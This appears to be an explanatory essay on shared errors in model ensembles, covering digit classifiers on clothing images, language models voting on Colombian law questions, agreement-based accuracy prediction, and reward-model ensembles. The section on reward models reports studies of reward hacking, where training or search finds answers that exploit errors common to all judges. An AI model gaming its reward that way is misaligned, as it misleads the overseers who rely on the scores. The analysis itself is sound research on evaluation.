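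The figure of 2.86 overstates the similarity to unanimous errors because two models that miss the same question count as correlated even if they give different wrong answers. Some questions are also harder for every model, which produces correlation without any shared misconception. The benchmark consists of ordinary questions with accepted answers, so it tests how models handle difficult questions rather than unfamiliar ones.

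A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7%, barely more than the best single model's 86.3%. Picking the best available answer to each question would have scored 95.1%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Bugaud reports that the weighted vote scored 0% on these, though this result largely follows from how those questions were selected.

Giving each family one vote raised accuracy on that group to 26%. But it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, so accuracy over the whole benchmark fell by about 0.1 points. A version that gave the more accurate families extra weight gained 0.49 points.

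### Fifteen language models and one wrong option

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law to check whether the models choose the same wrong answer. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random from the three wrong options would match a third of the time. If the average includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, the true rate of matching errors is lower.

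A majority vote of the 15 models had an accuracy of 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best single model and 0.746 for the average model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote beat a model picked at random by about ten points on average. Shared errors reduced the benefit of voting. If each model were right 74.6% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 98% of the questions.

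Disagreement was still a useful warning on this test. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on only five. A user who accepted an answer only when every model gave it would therefore accept at most 100 answers, 95 of them right. This rule would leave about two-thirds of the questions unanswered but remove nearly all the errors. On clothing images, the same rule would accept only errors, because every digit label is wrong.

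Three of the questions are closer to the clothing case. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt, and at most one model got each right. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues think was too recent for the models' training data. A lawyer without the documents would ask for them, but the models had to choose one of four options. Unlike the digit labels for clothing images, though, one of those options was correct, and three questions are too few to show how models generally behave on unfamiliar material.

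Manrique and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy gave similar answers, whoever had made them. But their measure of similarity counts correct answers as well as mistakes. Two models with accuracies of 0.905 and 0.869 must agree on at least 77% of the questions because both are usually right. The result is therefore little evidence about whether models from one developer share mistakes, and it doesn't clearly conflict with Bugaud's families.

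### Common and individual errors in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers for quality. Reward hacking occurs when training, or a search through many candidate answers, exploits errors in that score and finds answers that score highly without being good. Using several reward models might prevent this if they don't all overrate the same answers.

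Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary of the results in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward training. All members shared some failures, so an answer could still exploit the whole ensemble. This setting is closer to unfamiliar inputs than a fixed set of questions is, because optimisation can push answers away from those the reward models learned to score.

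Afrin and Shihab's own analysis separates the two kinds of error. In its simplest form, judge j scores an answer as

score(j) = quality + c + u(j)

where c is an error common to all judges and u(j) is that judge's individual error. The judges' scores are on the same scale, and the errors are independent of one another and average zero. For J judges, this gives

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

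expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. The common error does not appear in the second formula because it shifts every score by the same amount, as the shared margin does in the linear model of an ensemble. Two invented panels of four judges show how misleading disagreement can be.

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average score's error | Expected disagreement |
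|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly common errors | 1 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Only individual errors | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The panel that disagrees less has about four times the error variance.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect the judges' common error from their scores alone. Suppose four judges all give one answer an 8 and another a 6. The first answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all four judges overrate the first by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the panel can show which case is true. A digit ensemble has the same problem when its members give identical outputs for a shirt and a neatly written 8.

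Searching for high scores makes the problem worse, because it tends to select answers with large positive errors. If a panel picks the best-scoring of K answers, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected error in the winner's score is at most

√(2 v ln K)

plus any constant offset for that prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the average score's error. Let the common and individual variances both be 1. With 32 answers, the limit is 3.7 for one judge, 2.9 for four and 2.6 for infinitely many. With 1,024 answers, it is 3.7 again for the infinite panel. In this example, searching through 32 times as many answers cancels the whole benefit of adding judges.

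In an audit of real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This count isn't comparable with Bugaud's 2.86, because the formula differs. For errors with equal variance and an average correlation of r, Afrin and Shihab's version is

J / [1 + (J − 1) r]

By this formula, Bugaud's 17 models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. The audit may also overstate the shared error, because it measured the judges' errors against another learned model's scores, and any mistake in those scores looks like an error that all the judges share.

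A second audit avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct candidate. This was 2.8 percentage points better than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No more elaborate way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at selecting correct answers.

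### When agreement predicts accuracy

Agreement between networks predicts accuracy well on many natural shifts, though it would be a poor warning sign if shared errors always dominated. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifted datasets, including photographs with artificial fog and satellite images from new regions. They measured how often each pair of networks gave the same label, first on familiar images and then on shifted ones, which can be done without knowing the correct labels.

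They converted each percentage with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. On many shifts, the pairs then fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted images) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar images) + b

Where accuracy also followed a line, its slope and intercept were nearly the same. One can therefore fit the slope a and intercept b without labels and use them to predict accuracy. For a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a is 0.857 and b is −0.205. If a network is right on 95% of familiar images, the predicted accuracy on the new ones is 88.6%, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

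Shared mistakes don't necessarily make the line method inaccurate, because it doesn't require agreement to equal accuracy. Treating raw agreement as accuracy gave average errors of 2.6 to 9 percentage points. The best version of the line method was off by about 2 points or less on most shifts where the line fitted well. Its average error was about 5 points on tissue images from new hospitals and on wildlife photographs from new cameras, where the line fitted badly.

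*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with ten methods for predicting accuracy, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy. The agreement method's rank correlation exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than for any other method, but the results varied widely.

| Shifted dataset | Rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy |
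|---|---|
| New photographs collected like ImageNet's | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage | 0.991 |
| Photographs chosen because a strong network misclassified them | 0.197 |
| Blond men, after training mostly on blond women and dark-haired men | 0.162 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | −0.637 |

Yu and colleagues note that networks trained on such data tend to label photographs of blond men "not blond" with high confidence, because the networks have learned to associate blond hair with women. If several networks rely on that association, they agree on the wrong label, and the method can fail. These are natural photographs with a correct label available, so the failure isn't confined to inputs like clothing images.

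### Why the prediction fails on clothing

Two networks can agree because both are right or because both give the same wrong label. No digit label is correct for a clothing image, so when two digit classifiers agree on one, they are making the same error.

A simple calculation shows why agreement often tracks accuracy on familiar images. With q(k) again the probability that a newly trained network labels an image k, two networks agree on it with probability

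q(0)² + q(1)² + … + q(9)²

Suppose these probabilities are well calibrated, so that among images with the same values of q, a share q(k) have the correct label k. The chance that one network is right is then q(0) × q(0) + q(1) × q(1) and so on, the same sum as for agreement, so agreement equals accuracy even though the networks sometimes share errors.

A digit classifier can never label a coat correctly, whatever the values of q. The sum of the squares of q is at least 0.10, and equals 0.10 only when all ten digits are equally likely. Two separately trained digit classifiers must therefore agree on at least 10% of clothing images on average.

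Baek and colleagues' line doesn't remove this gap. Suppose pairs of digit classifiers agree on 98% of digits and 60% of garments. A line through that point predicts that a network with 98% accuracy on digits will classify 60% of garments correctly. The true figure is zero, which no finite slope and intercept could give, because the probit of zero is minus infinity. Checking whether the pairs fall on a line might not expose the mistake, because the line could fit well if networks that agree more on digits also agree more on clothing.

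Both studies were about accuracy, so each test image needed a correct label among the networks' classes. ObjectNet is a set of photographs in 313 classes, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 113 that also exist in ImageNet, the networks' training set. Images from the other 200 classes would have been closer to the clothing images, which have no correct label for a digit classifier to choose.

### How far the digit case carries over

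Clothing images make the limits of agreement easy to demonstrate because anyone can see that every digit label is wrong. With language models, experts must first establish the right answer, and Manrique and colleagues still found a faulty option in one of their questions after several rounds of review. Afrin and Shihab's proof doesn't depend on the size of the judge models, so if larger models all overrate the same answer, comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

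The rate of unanimous errors among digit classifiers can't be used to estimate the rate among language models, or vice versa. Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers agreed confidently on a wrong label for most sneakers, while all 15 language models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the legal questions. The classifiers were nearly identical networks with no right answer available, whereas the language models were more varied and had a right answer available. The effect of adding members to a digit ensemble also can't show what happens when someone adds a model with different training data.

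Unlike a digit classifier, a language model can write that it doesn't know. The studies above provide little evidence of how often models would do so. The legal questions required models to choose one of four options. On the same study's free-text questions, only about half the laws the models cited were correct, but the prompts explicitly asked for a legal source, which may have encouraged the models to make one up. A closer equivalent of the clothing test would give several language models questions with no correct option, allow them to decline, and count how often those that answer choose the same option.
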